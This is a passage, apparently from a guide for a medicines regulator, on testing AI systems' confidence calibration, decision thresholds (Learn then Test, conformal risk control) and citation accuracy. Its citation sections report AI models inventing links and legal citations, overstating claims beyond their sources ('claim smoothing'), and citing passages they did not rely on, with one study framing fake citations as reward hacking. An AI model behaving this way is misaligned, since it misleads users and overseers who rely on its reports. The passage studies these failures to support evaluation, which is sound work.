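Many developers then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, an overconfident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Yaldiz and colleagues compared this with supervised training, in which the model learns directly from the correct answers, on small Qwen3 models. For the largest, with 8 billion parameters, the results on common-sense questions were:

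| Additional training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 83.8% | 0.148 |
| Reinforcement learning with a calibration term | 82.4% | 0.106 |

The calibration term leaves the answer token's probability high when the answer is right and pushes the probabilities towards an even split among the options when it is wrong. This reduced accuracy somewhat here, but on a second set of questions outside the training data, it raised accuracy from 94.4% to 95.6% and lowered ECE from 0.049 to 0.018.

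For models that state their confidence in words, researchers can build a scoring rule into the reward. One method, RLCR, subtracts the Brier loss:

reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.04 at 20%. The model can't gain by giving wrong answers with low confidence. If it is right with probability *p* and states *p*, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², which rises with accuracy.

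In practice, this reward improves calibration more than discrimination. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with it, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. Before training, the model almost always stated one of a few high confidence values. Training can only reward values that the model states, and the researchers prove that the push towards or away from a value is proportional to how often the model already states it. So the model mostly shifted between its usual values, which was enough to bring its average confidence closer to its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

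CalibSFT teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 80% for the right ones and 30% for the wrong ones. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers for each target, but learns to imitate the reasoning only from right answers. Across 16 sets of questions and five kinds of reinforcement learning, CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination while accuracy stayed about the same.

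These methods need access to the model's weights, so a regulator that rents a commercial model can't use them. It can ask the provider how it handles confidence during training. The regulator should also repeat its calibration test whenever the provider updates the model, since an update that raises accuracy may worsen calibration.

### A confidence for each claim

A single confidence level for a whole report can hide a weak claim. If a liver-injury report depends on six independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all six are right is only 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 74%. With a separate confidence level for each claim, an assessor could see which one to check first.

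In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration of individual claims with six models. GPT-4o-mini split each answer into claims of at most fifteen words. The researchers gave each claim a confidence score based on how often it appeared in repeated answers, a check by a model, or a mixture of the two. They then adjusted these scores using separate questions with known answers.

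The gains were uneven across metrics and models. On trivia questions, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.006 with claim-level confidence, compared with 0.096 for a standard adjustment of the whole answer's confidence. But claim-level confidence had a worse Brier score (0.208 against 0.165) and a worse AUROC (62% against 77%). Scores for claims and whole answers are not strictly comparable, but this looks like the common case where confidence matches accuracy on average but separates right from wrong less well. For two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, claim-level confidence gave a higher ECE than simply using the probability of the whole answer.

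Claim-level confidence failed badly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions and false premises. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.412 with this method and 0.118 with the standard adjustment. The model made fluent false claims and rated them highly, so splitting its answer into claims only gave each mistake its own high confidence score. Cross-examination, in which a model asks follow-up questions to expose contradictions, lowered GPT-4o's ECE to 0.112 but gave Mistral 7B an ECE of 0.997. Abbasli and colleagues recommend adding an active check, such as cross-examination or a search for outside evidence, when a question may rest on a false premise.

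A regulator could easily ask a question with a false premise by accident, such as "Which reports show that the medicine caused liver failure?" when none do. The test should include files in which no report shows this, to see whether the system rejects the premise or confidently names reports anyway.

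## Error rates among the conclusions that are acted on

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages over all of a system's conclusions, but a decision depends only on the conclusions that pass its threshold. Two systems with the same ECE can therefore carry very different risks.

Suppose two systems are perfectly calibrated on four-fifths of their conclusions, none of which reaches 99% confidence. On the remaining fifth, the overconfident system states 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while the underconfident system states 60% and is right 69% of the time. Both are off by 9 points on a fifth of their conclusions, so both have an ECE of 0.2 × 0.09, or 0.018. The table shows how much the regulator loses through miscalibration on each conclusion in that fifth.

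| Decision | Threshold | Overconfident system | Underconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read first | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B: investigate | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| C: suspend | 99% | 9 | 0 |

In decision C, the regulator acts on the conclusions stated at 99%, for an expected gain of 0.90 − 0.10 × 99, or −9. If the system had stated the accurate confidence of 90%, the regulator would have deferred those conclusions and lost nothing. The regulator defers the conclusions stated at 60%, and would have done the same if the system had stated 69%. An ECE of 0.018 would look excellent in a test report, but it doesn't show which of these systems the regulator has.

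### How much miscalibration can cost

The loss from miscalibration, or *regret*, is the difference between two results: what the regulator would gain if it knew the true accuracy at each confidence level, and what it gains by taking the stated confidence at face value. Let *t* be the threshold, *c* a stated confidence and *a* the accuracy at that confidence. Acting on such a conclusion has an expected gain of (1 + λ)(*a* − *t*). If *c* and *a* are on the same side of *t*, the regulator makes the right choice anyway and loses nothing. If they are on opposite sides, it loses

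(1 + λ) × |*a* − *t*|

Since *t* then lies between *a* and *c*, this is never more than (1 + λ) × |*a* − *c*|. Averaging over all conclusions gives

average loss ≤ (1 + λ) × ECE

For decision C and an ECE of 0.018, the limit is 1.8 units per conclusion. The overconfident system reaches this limit because it loses 9 units per conclusion on a fifth of its conclusions. The underconfident system loses nothing.

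Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, extend this reasoning to all possible decisions. Their *calibration decision loss* (CDL) is the largest average loss that a system's miscalibration could cause in any decision whose payoffs run from 0 to 1. Multiplying by 1 + λ converts it to the regulator's units. They prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

The factor of 2 covers decisions in which either choice can turn out badly, unlike deferral, which always gains 0 here. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) shows why it is needed. A forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. The ECE is about 0.5. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day, but would be right every day if the forecasts matched the true frequencies.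 If a right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the loss is 1, about twice the ECE.

The upper bound is useful when little is at stake. In decision A, an ECE of 0.018 limits the loss to 0.036 units per conclusion, so the regulator need not check further. But guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 units in decision C would require an ECE below 0.001. In the simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, so no realistic test could confirm an ECE that low.

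The lower bound means every miscalibrated system causes a loss in some decision. With an ECE of 0.018, that loss might be as small as 0.0003 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the decision might be one the regulator never faces. Hu and Wu also show that the largest loss among decisions with a single threshold is at least half the worst-case loss. An evaluator who doesn't know how others will use a system can therefore bound the loss from any decision by calculating the loss at every possible threshold and doubling the largest.

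Another response is to raise the threshold to allow for miscalibration. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, derive the threshold that minimises the worst possible regret when an evaluator knows only a limit on the ECE. If *t* is above 1 − ECE, the new threshold is

ECE × *t*/(1 − *t*), or 100% if that is lower

With an ECE of 0.018, the threshold for decision B stays at 90%. For decision C, the formula gives 0.018 × 99, or 1.78, so the threshold becomes 100% and the regulator never acts. If the regulator knew that no single confidence level was off by more than 1.8 points, a similar formula would set the threshold at 99.8%. These rules protect against the worst system within the error limit, so they can be much too strict for an ordinary one. When Rothblum and Yona tried the ECE rule on data about brain injuries, it helped models trained on few patients, but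 models trained on more patients lost much of their benefit when a large calibration error was assumed.

### Estimating decision loss from a sample

ECE can jump when confidences change very slightly, so researchers have proposed smoother measures. The rain forecasts also show how these can mislead. One such measure is the *distance to calibration*, the average amount by which the confidences would have to move to become calibrated. Moving every forecast to 50% changes it by only 0.01 percentage points, so the distance is about 0.0001, even though the person with the umbrella is wrong every day. The closely related *smooth calibration error* is just as small. Hartline and colleagues prove that adding suitable random noise to the confidences reduces the decision loss to roughly the square root of the distance. The noise makes 50.01% and 49.99% almost impossible to tell apart, so the person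 would be right about half the time.

CDL has the opposite problem, because nobody can estimate it reliably from a sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a perfectly calibrated system whose confidences are spread evenly between one-third and two-thirds. The confidences have so many decimal places that each value occurs only once in a test, so the accuracy at that value is either 0% or 100%. The system therefore looks badly miscalibrated, and its measured CDL stays above 0.11 however many cases the evaluator adds.

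Their solution is to round the confidences before acting on them. The measure they propose, *soft-binned calibration decision loss* (SCDL), works roughly as follows:

1. Round each confidence at random to one of the two nearest points on a grid, with probabilities that leave its average unchanged.
2. Calculate the approximate decision loss at every threshold on the grid, ignoring gaps small enough to come from the rounding, and take the largest.
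3. Repeat with grids of different spacing, and choose the one that best balances the loss against the spacing.

If the user rounds in the same way before acting, the average loss in any decision is at most four times the SCDL. The estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. Halving the error for grouped ECE takes about eight times as many. In one simulation with 1,000 cases, the SCDL estimate was 0.016 with a standard deviation of 0.003, while a measure based on grouped ECE had a standard deviation of 0.011. However, when the researchers reversed a model's predictions, grouped ECE tracked the actual loss in one decision more closely than SCDL did.

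SCDL would suit a developer whose customers face many different decisions, but it is too coarse for decision C. An SCDL of 0.016 guarantees only that the loss is at most 4 × 0.016 × 100, or 6.4 units per conclusion. It also requires rounding confidences to multiples of 1/64. A confidence of 99% would be rounded at random to either 98.4% or 100%, so the regulator would suspend sales on 36% of such conclusions. The regulator knows which decisions it faces, so it can measure their error rates directly.

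### Counting errors above the threshold

In the direct test, the regulator counts errors only among the conclusions that pass the threshold, then calculates an upper bound on their error rate. The next table shows the results for the 200 conclusions whose ECE was 0.0935, starting with the most confident.

| Act on conclusions stated at | Acted on | Errors | Error rate | Error rate of those just added |
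|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30 (15%) | 3 | 10.0% | 10% |
| 95% or more | 110 (55%) | 19 | 17.3% | 20% |
| 80% or more | 160 (80%) | 31 | 19.4% | 24% |
| 60% or more | 200 (100%) | 45 | 22.5% | 35% |

The system fails for both decisions B and C. In decision C, the regulator would act on 30 conclusions, 3 of which are wrong. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 24%, far above the limit of 1%. This is unlikely to be bad luck, since a system with a true error rate of 1% would make three or more errors in 30 only 0.3% of the time. In decision B, the regulator would act on 110 conclusions with an error rate of 17.3% and lose an average of 0.73 units on each.

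Plotting the error rate against the share of cases acted on gives an *accuracy–coverage curve*, also called a risk–coverage curve. It shows how both would change if the regulator moved the threshold. Here the error rate never falls below 10%, so the regulator can't make the system safe enough for decision C by raising the threshold. A high threshold would work well for another system with the same overall error rate of 22.5% if that system made almost no errors in its most confident third of cases. The curve is least certain at high thresholds, where it is based on the fewest cases, so the plot should include the upper bounds.

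The last column matters because a group's overall error rate can be acceptable even when some of its conclusions aren't worth acting on. Suppose λ is 4, so the error rate has to stay below 20%. Acting on everything stated at 80% or more meets that limit, with an error rate of 19.4%. But the conclusions stated at 80% are wrong 24% of the time, and acting on them loses an average of 0.2 units each. The regulator would do better to act only on conclusions stated at 95% or more. It should therefore check the error rate of the conclusions just above the threshold, if there are enough of them, as well as that of the whole group.

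### Learn then Test

If the threshold derived from λ fails, the regulator can look for a stricter one. But if it tries many thresholds on the same files and picks the one with the lowest error rate, that rate may be low only by chance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this by treating each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test.

Suppose that a newer version of the system reads 999 files with known answers, and the regulator wants 95% confidence that at most 10% of acted-on conclusions are wrong. It proceeds as follows:

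1. Before looking at the results, list the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest: 99%, 97%, 95%, 93% and 90%.
2. For the strictest, count the acted-on conclusions and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were 10%. This is the *p-value*.
4. If the p-value is 5% or less, the threshold passes. Move on to the next one.
5. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If the first one fails, defer every file.

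| Threshold | Acted on | Errors | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60 | 1 | 1.4% | Pass |
| 97% | 100 | 3 | 0.8% | Pass |
| 95% | 140 | 7 | 2.6% | Pass |
| 93% | 170 | 12 | 12.2% | Fail, so stop |

The regulator uses 95% and never tests 90%. The error rate at 93% was 7.1%, but 170 conclusions are too few to rule out a true rate of 10%.

The regulator can use the full 5% for each threshold when it tests them in a fixed order, because it can make its first wrong approval only at the first threshold whose true error rate is too high. If the thresholds had no natural order, the regulator could use the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of candidate thresholds. Each p-value would then have to be 1% or less, and only the 97% threshold would pass. For decision C, the strictest threshold would need 299 acted-on conclusions without an error to pass under fixed-order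 testing, and 459 under the Bonferroni correction.

The guarantee concerns the random choice of test files. If the regulator repeated the procedure with many fresh samples, at least 95% of the repeats would end with a threshold whose true error rate is 10% or less, or with no threshold. The system doesn't have to be calibrated, since the method uses its confidence only to rank conclusions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) likewise describes such guarantees as holding however good or bad the model is. With a poor model, though, people have to assess more files.

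### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* is simpler but promises less. It limits an average loss that can only fall, or stay the same, as the threshold rises. The share of all files that lead to a wrong investigation is such a loss, because a stricter threshold never adds an error. Suppose that the regulator wants this share to be at most 1%. With *k* errors among *n* files, it chooses the lowest threshold for which

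(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.01

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the chance that the next file produces an error. With 999 files, the rule permits up to nine errors. In the table, the 95% threshold qualifies with seven errors, but the 93% threshold has twelve, so the regulator again uses 95%.

This guarantee averages over both the sample used to set the threshold and the next file. Some samples will produce a threshold that is too loose, and the guarantee still holds if others make up for it, whereas Learn then Test limits how often the threshold is too loose. The 1% limit also counts errors as a share of all files, so if the system acted on only 2% of files, half of the conclusions it acted on could be wrong and the regulator would still meet the limit.

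This method doesn't work for the error rate among conclusions that are acted on, because loosening the threshold lowers that rate when it adds a right conclusion and raises it when it adds a wrong one. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that an earlier method for controlling this rate can fail. The earlier method chose the loosest threshold that met the target on the sample, with a small allowance for chance. In an exact calculation with 25 cases and a target of 20%, the resulting error rate was 20.8%. The excess is small, but it occurred even though the kind of cases stayed the same, so the earlier method can't guarantee its target.

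Their replacement starts from a strict threshold, called an anchor, and uses separate data to confirm that its error rate is well below the target. It then loosens the threshold, but adds only as many cases as the anchor's safety margin can cover if the added cases have a high error rate. On a set of common-sense questions with a 20% target, this raised the share of answers that one Qwen model could give from 67.3% to 77.5%, while the error rate rose from 5.4% to 7.8%. The added answers were wrong 23% of the time, so the overall error rate was again much lower than the rate among the answers closest to the threshold. On trivia questions, where the safety margins were small, another Qwen model could give only 0.4% of its answers.

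This new guarantee also averages over samples, although the anchor has a separate 95% guarantee. Learn then Test accepted more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons, and its guarantee applies to the particular threshold in use. Learn then Test therefore seems the better choice for a regulator that sets a threshold once and relies on it for a year.

### Subgroups and changes in the cases

All of these guarantees assume that future files resemble the test files. Suppose that acted-on conclusions are wrong 4% of the time for established medicines and 25% of the time for new ones. If new medicines supply 10% of the acted-on conclusions, the overall error rate is 6.1%. If their share rises to 40%, the overall error rate rises to 12.4% and exceeds the 10% limit, even though the error rate for each kind of medicine hasn't changed.

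Salem and Pontes (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that standard conformal risk control exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials after a mild change in the mix of groups. They propose a method that enforces the limit within every group the user defines. On a set of science questions, it never exceeded the limit for the two more accurate of the three small models they tested.

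Separate limits protect the regulator against a change in the mix of groups, but not against a change within a group, such as a new style of report. They also need more data. Showing that the error rate is below 10% in one group takes 29 acted-on conclusions without an error. Showing this for ten groups at once, with 95% confidence overall, takes 51 in each. The regulator should therefore choose in advance a few groups where it has reason to expect more errors, and defer files from any group too small to test.

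Rothblum and Yona trained a model on patients with brain injuries to predict who would die within six months. The model had no data on which patients had suffered from a lack of oxygen, and it was much less well calibrated for those patients. At some thresholds, using it was worse for them than using no model. A more cautious threshold, calculated by assuming an expected calibration error of 0.2, removed almost all of the harm.

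The regulator can see how quickly performance changes by setting the threshold on older files and testing it on the newest ones. After that, it can watch the share of files that pass the threshold. A sudden rise from 14% to 25% would suggest that the files or the system had changed, and the regulator could notice this long before it learned which conclusions were right. A steady share is only weak evidence that the error rate is steady, because the system might be making more errors with the same confidence.

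### What recalibration can repair

The regulator can correct the confidences instead of moving the threshold. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into a corrected probability. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it works with fairly few cases, but it fits badly if the true relationship has another shape. *Isotonic regression* fits a series of steps that never go down. If conclusions stated at 95% were right less often than those stated at 80%, it would assign both groups their combined accuracy. It can fit more shapes than Platt scaling but needs more data.

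For the regulator's 200 conclusions, isotonic regression would change the confidence levels of 60%, 80%, 95% and 99% to 65%, 76%, 80% and 90%. That would stop the losses, because the regulator would defer everything in decision C and act only on the top group in decision B, which breaks even. These corrections need testing on fresh files, because they fit the original ones too well. They also leave the accuracy–coverage curve unchanged, since the same conclusions are still in the top group and 10% of them are still wrong.

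Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, explain this limit by splitting the average squared error of a confidence score into three parts:

- the uncertainty that would remain even with all the available information
- the information that the score leaves out
- the error in converting the score to a probability

Recalibration can reduce only the part of the squared error that comes from miscalibration. In one example, a model states 90% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time, and all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Changing 90% to 80% makes it perfectly calibrated but lowers the squared error only from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining error persists because the model still gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. A reviewer who looked for conversions between minutes and hours could find every mistake.

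Recalibration usually needs cases with known answers, which are scarce when the files have just changed. Dey and colleagues train a second model to predict which answers are right, apply it to new cases without known answers, and fit the isotonic steps to its predictions. Across six changes of subject, task or difficulty, the average squared error was 4.9 to 16.4% lower than with steps fitted to the old cases. But if the second model is consistently too optimistic about the new cases, adding more new cases doesn't help. The regulator would still need some known answers to check the result.

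Confidences that score better can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose a system states 99% for a fifth of its conclusions and is right on 99.5% of them. It states 80% for the rest and is right on 60%. A smooth correction changes these confidences to 98% and 61%. ECE falls from 0.161 to 0.011, and the Brier score improves too. The improvement comes from the lower group, which the regulator in decision C defers with or without the correction. But the top fifth's confidence becomes less accurate, and the regulator now defers those conclusions too, giving up an expected gain of 0.50 on each.

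Dey and colleagues found a similar effect with a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, using a confidence threshold of 90% for accepting answers without review. Adapting the model's confidences to harder problems had no clear effect on squared error, but it lowered the highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero. A further comparison gave both methods the same number of known answers. In 23 of 24 settings, choosing a threshold directly on the original scores led to lower average losses than recalibrating the scores. If the regulator has only enough solved files to do one or the other, it should probably use them to choose the threshold.

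## Checking citations

Citations are supposed to help an evaluator check a particular conclusion, whereas a confidence level shows how often conclusions like it are right. For each citation, the evaluator can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim attached to it, and whether the answer depended on it.

A program can check in seconds that a cited source exists. Checking that the source supports the claim is harder because it means reading the source. Checking whether the answer depended on the source is hardest. Nobody can tell that from the finished answer, so the evaluator has to change the evidence and run the system again.

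### Scoring an answer

The regulator can score the citations in an answer as follows:

1. Split the answer into separate claims, keeping enough context for each to make sense alone.
2. Mark the claims that need a source. A number or a finding needs one, but an introductory phrase doesn't.
3. Pair each claim with the citations attached to it.
4. Look up each source and record whether it exists.
5. Read each source and record whether it backs the claim.

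*Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claims. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a source that are supported by their citations. Suppose the system's answer about liver injury contains eight claims that need a source. Six have one citation each and two have none. One citation gives a report number that isn't in the file, and another points to a real report that doesn't support the claim. The other four citations support their claims, so precision is 4/6, or 67%, and recall is 4/8, or 50%.

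Precision alone can flatter a system. If this one kept only its safest citation, precision would rise to 100% while recall fell to 12.5%.

Definitions of citation recall and precision also vary. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way of training research agents, gives a claim zero for recall if it needs a citation and has none. Its precision test is lenient, because a source passes if it backs some of the claim's key points. A strict rule would require each source to support the whole claim. If "two patients developed jaundice" cites two reports with one patient each, the reports support the claim only together, so the strict rule would give it full recall and zero precision. The regulator should therefore choose its rule before the test.

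Both measures count every claim equally. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model was asked how long a character in a novel was in a coma. It cited sources for the novel's title, which was already in the question, but none for its answer of three months. The regulator should therefore list the claims that a decision depends on, such as when the injury began, and score them separately.

### Whether the source exists

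An assessor can check a citation to one of the regulator's own safety reports by searching the database for a report with that number in the medicine's file. They can check a citation to a published paper by searching for its title and authors. Web pages are harder to check, because a link that fails may be invented or may point to a real page that has gone offline.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates dead links from invented ones. The University of Pennsylvania researchers requested each address, then searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, for the ones that failed. If the archive had a copy from any date, they classed the link as dead, and otherwise as invented. They didn't count sites that refused automated visitors as failures.

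Their first collection contained 53,090 links from AI-written answers to the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports. The published results for ten systems cover 23,269 of those links. The table shows five of the ten.

| System | Links | Failed | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
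| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Across all ten, 3 to 13% of links were invented and 5 to 18% failed for either reason. The archive doesn't hold every page, so a real page it never copied counts as invented. The researchers describe their figures as lower bounds, but this error inflates them.

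In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions that experts had written in 32 fields. Of the 168,021 links collected, 8.2% failed. The failure rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and was 10.8% in healthcare and medicine. These figures combine dead and invented links. The researchers took the links from the models' search results, so some may lead to pages the answers never cited.

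Models can repair most of these failures themselves. The researchers gave the three models a link-testing tool and had them answer 435 of the questions. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another 10 to 20% of links gave no clear result, often because a site blocked the tool. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links failed. The tool only checks that a page opens, so a model could still replace a broken link with a working page that doesn't support the claim.

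The regulator should report confirmed, invented and uncheckable citations separately, because some uncheckable citations may be invented. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), law had the lowest rate of invented citations under a neutral prompt, at about 18%. But legal citations were uncheckable almost a hundred times as often as academic ones, and the study's main count treated uncheckable citations as not invented. A person should also review every citation that a program flags as invented, because automatic flags can exaggerate the problem. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education, and cautious manual checks confirmed only 30 as invented.

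Rao and colleagues recount that in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the court sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up.

Removing invented material may not be enough to repair a brief. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking its citations. The corrected brief dropped the quotation marks around invented quotations but still misstated what real cases had decided, an error that checking only whether the cases exist would have missed.

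### Whether the source supports the claim

Onweller and colleagues automated the support check in their May 2026 study of fourteen models. A program paired each sentence of a report with its citations, and a language model judged whether each cited page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts. Facts counted as unsupported if the page contradicted them, left them out or left them uncertain.

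For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and 81 to 96% of citations led to a page on the right topic, so a reader who clicks a link and glances at the page would usually find nothing wrong. But the share of citations where the page supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make:

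| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Support fell by an average of 42 percentage points, while more than 92% of links worked at every depth. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts when they have to combine more sources. That is plausible, but several features of the study make its figures hard to interpret.

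The researchers cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, before judging its relevance, and apparently did the same before judging support. If so, a fact further down the page would count as missing. They didn't test longer extracts, so it is unclear how much this lowered the scores. If deeper searches lead to longer documents, the cutoff could also explain part of the fall.

The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it as well. This suits writers who cite once per paragraph. But if a paragraph has four sentences and the source supports only the last, the citation passes one check out of four, even if the citation was only for that sentence. Checking just the last sentence would give a score of 100% and overlook three claims with no source. Counting those three as failures of recall would be clearer.

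Finally, people reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the judge. Readers therefore can't correct the scores for the judge's errors the way the regulator could with its own labelled cases. The number of questions is also uncertain. The paper gives it as 130, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% fit 30 questions per model, not 130.

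In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared their automated judge, which sorts sentences into categories such as "hallucination" and "insufficient citations", with human labellers. Two people labelled each of 50 sentences, and a third settled disagreements. The judge matched the final label 76% of the time. Its agreement with the final labels was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 between the two people. This suggests the judge was somewhat less reliable than a second person, though 50 sentences is a small sample.

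### Why support scores differ

Reported citation accuracy is much higher on DeepResearch Bench, which supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions. According to Rao and colleagues, it ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94% for a Claude model with search.

Broken links explain little of the gap, although the benchmark assumes that cited pages will open. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most broken links of the eleven commercial models in Onweller and colleagues' study, and excluding them would raise its support score only from 48.5% to about 51.5%. More of the gap may come from the shortened pages, the rule for uncited sentences and the strict treatment of uncertain facts. The two tests also covered different systems, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. The regulator can't use either range to predict how its own system will do. It should give the judge the full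 text of each report and have two assessors label a sample of the system's own claims and citations.

If support is low, the next step is to find where the errors enter. In many research systems, some AI agents search and summarise, and a main agent writes the report. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through three such systems. Agents that summarised one document at a time had error rates between 1% and 15%. But in AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, summaries that combined all the pages found by a search had errors in 62% of sentences. AI-Q's main agent introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Telling it to avoid uncited information and giving it excerpts from the sources instead of another agent's notes raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points.

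Some of the newest systems rarely open the pages they cite. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the logs behind 65 reports from each of two models. GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 19% of the 496 documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 2% of 1,458. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned, which for Luna was typically an extract of about 585 characters. An extract can support a single fact, but it may omit the conditions under which a finding holds.

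An automated judge rated 29% of Luna's main claims and 61% of Sonnet 5's as materially stronger than the cited documents justified. When the researchers gave the models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, those shares fell to 12% and 25%. Making only one of these changes helped less. The judge gave the same score as a human annotator on 56% of claims, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other, so small differences between models mean little. The regulator should at least log which reports its system opens and supply the full text of any report it cites.

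A source can also support a claim and still be unreliable. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 invented citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. If the system repeats a claim from one of those papers, the paper may support the claim even though the evidence it cites doesn't exist. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to the reliability of the source. For a claim that could decide a suspension, an assessor has to check those steps by hand.

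### Whether the answer depended on the source

Logs can show that a system opened a report, but not that the report affected the answer. Wallat and colleagues looked for unused citations with a *planting probe*:

1. Give the model a question and several passages, and record a claim in its answer and the passage it cites.
2. Copy a few words of that claim to the end of a passage that the model didn't cite for it. Leave the original source in place.
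3. Ask the question again and see whether the citation moves to the altered passage.

Khan and Bhuyan give an example in which a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a different Batman story. The added words are no real evidence, so a citation that marks where the answer came from should not change. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

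The original study tested Command R+, a model designed to answer with citations, on questions based on Wikipedia. When the researchers planted words in relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, it then cited those passages 57% of the time. The rate was 55% for passages it had already cited for something else and 12% for random passages. These percentages cover only the roughly two-thirds of cases in which the original claim reappeared in the new answer.

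In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the probe on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and added a control in which they planted nothing. The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another claim. On one set of questions, the model cited all 69 such passages without planting, because the researchers had selected them on that basis. After planting, it cited 58 of them (84%) somewhere in its answer, which therefore doesn't show that planting caused the citations. The original study had no such control, so its 55% is harder to interpret.

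For retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited, the control rate is zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model then gives its original answer. Any citation of these passages is therefore an effect of the planting. The model cited them for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third set and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model with further training to search and answer correctly did no better overall.

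After planting, the words are in the passage, so a model told to answer from the passages may move its citation simply because it is following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and didn't check by hand how often it happened. The probe also tests only how the model chooses a citation, so it can't show where the model got the answer. A model could learn the answer from the article about Ledger and then cite whichever passage best matches the answer's wording.

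### Changing the evidence

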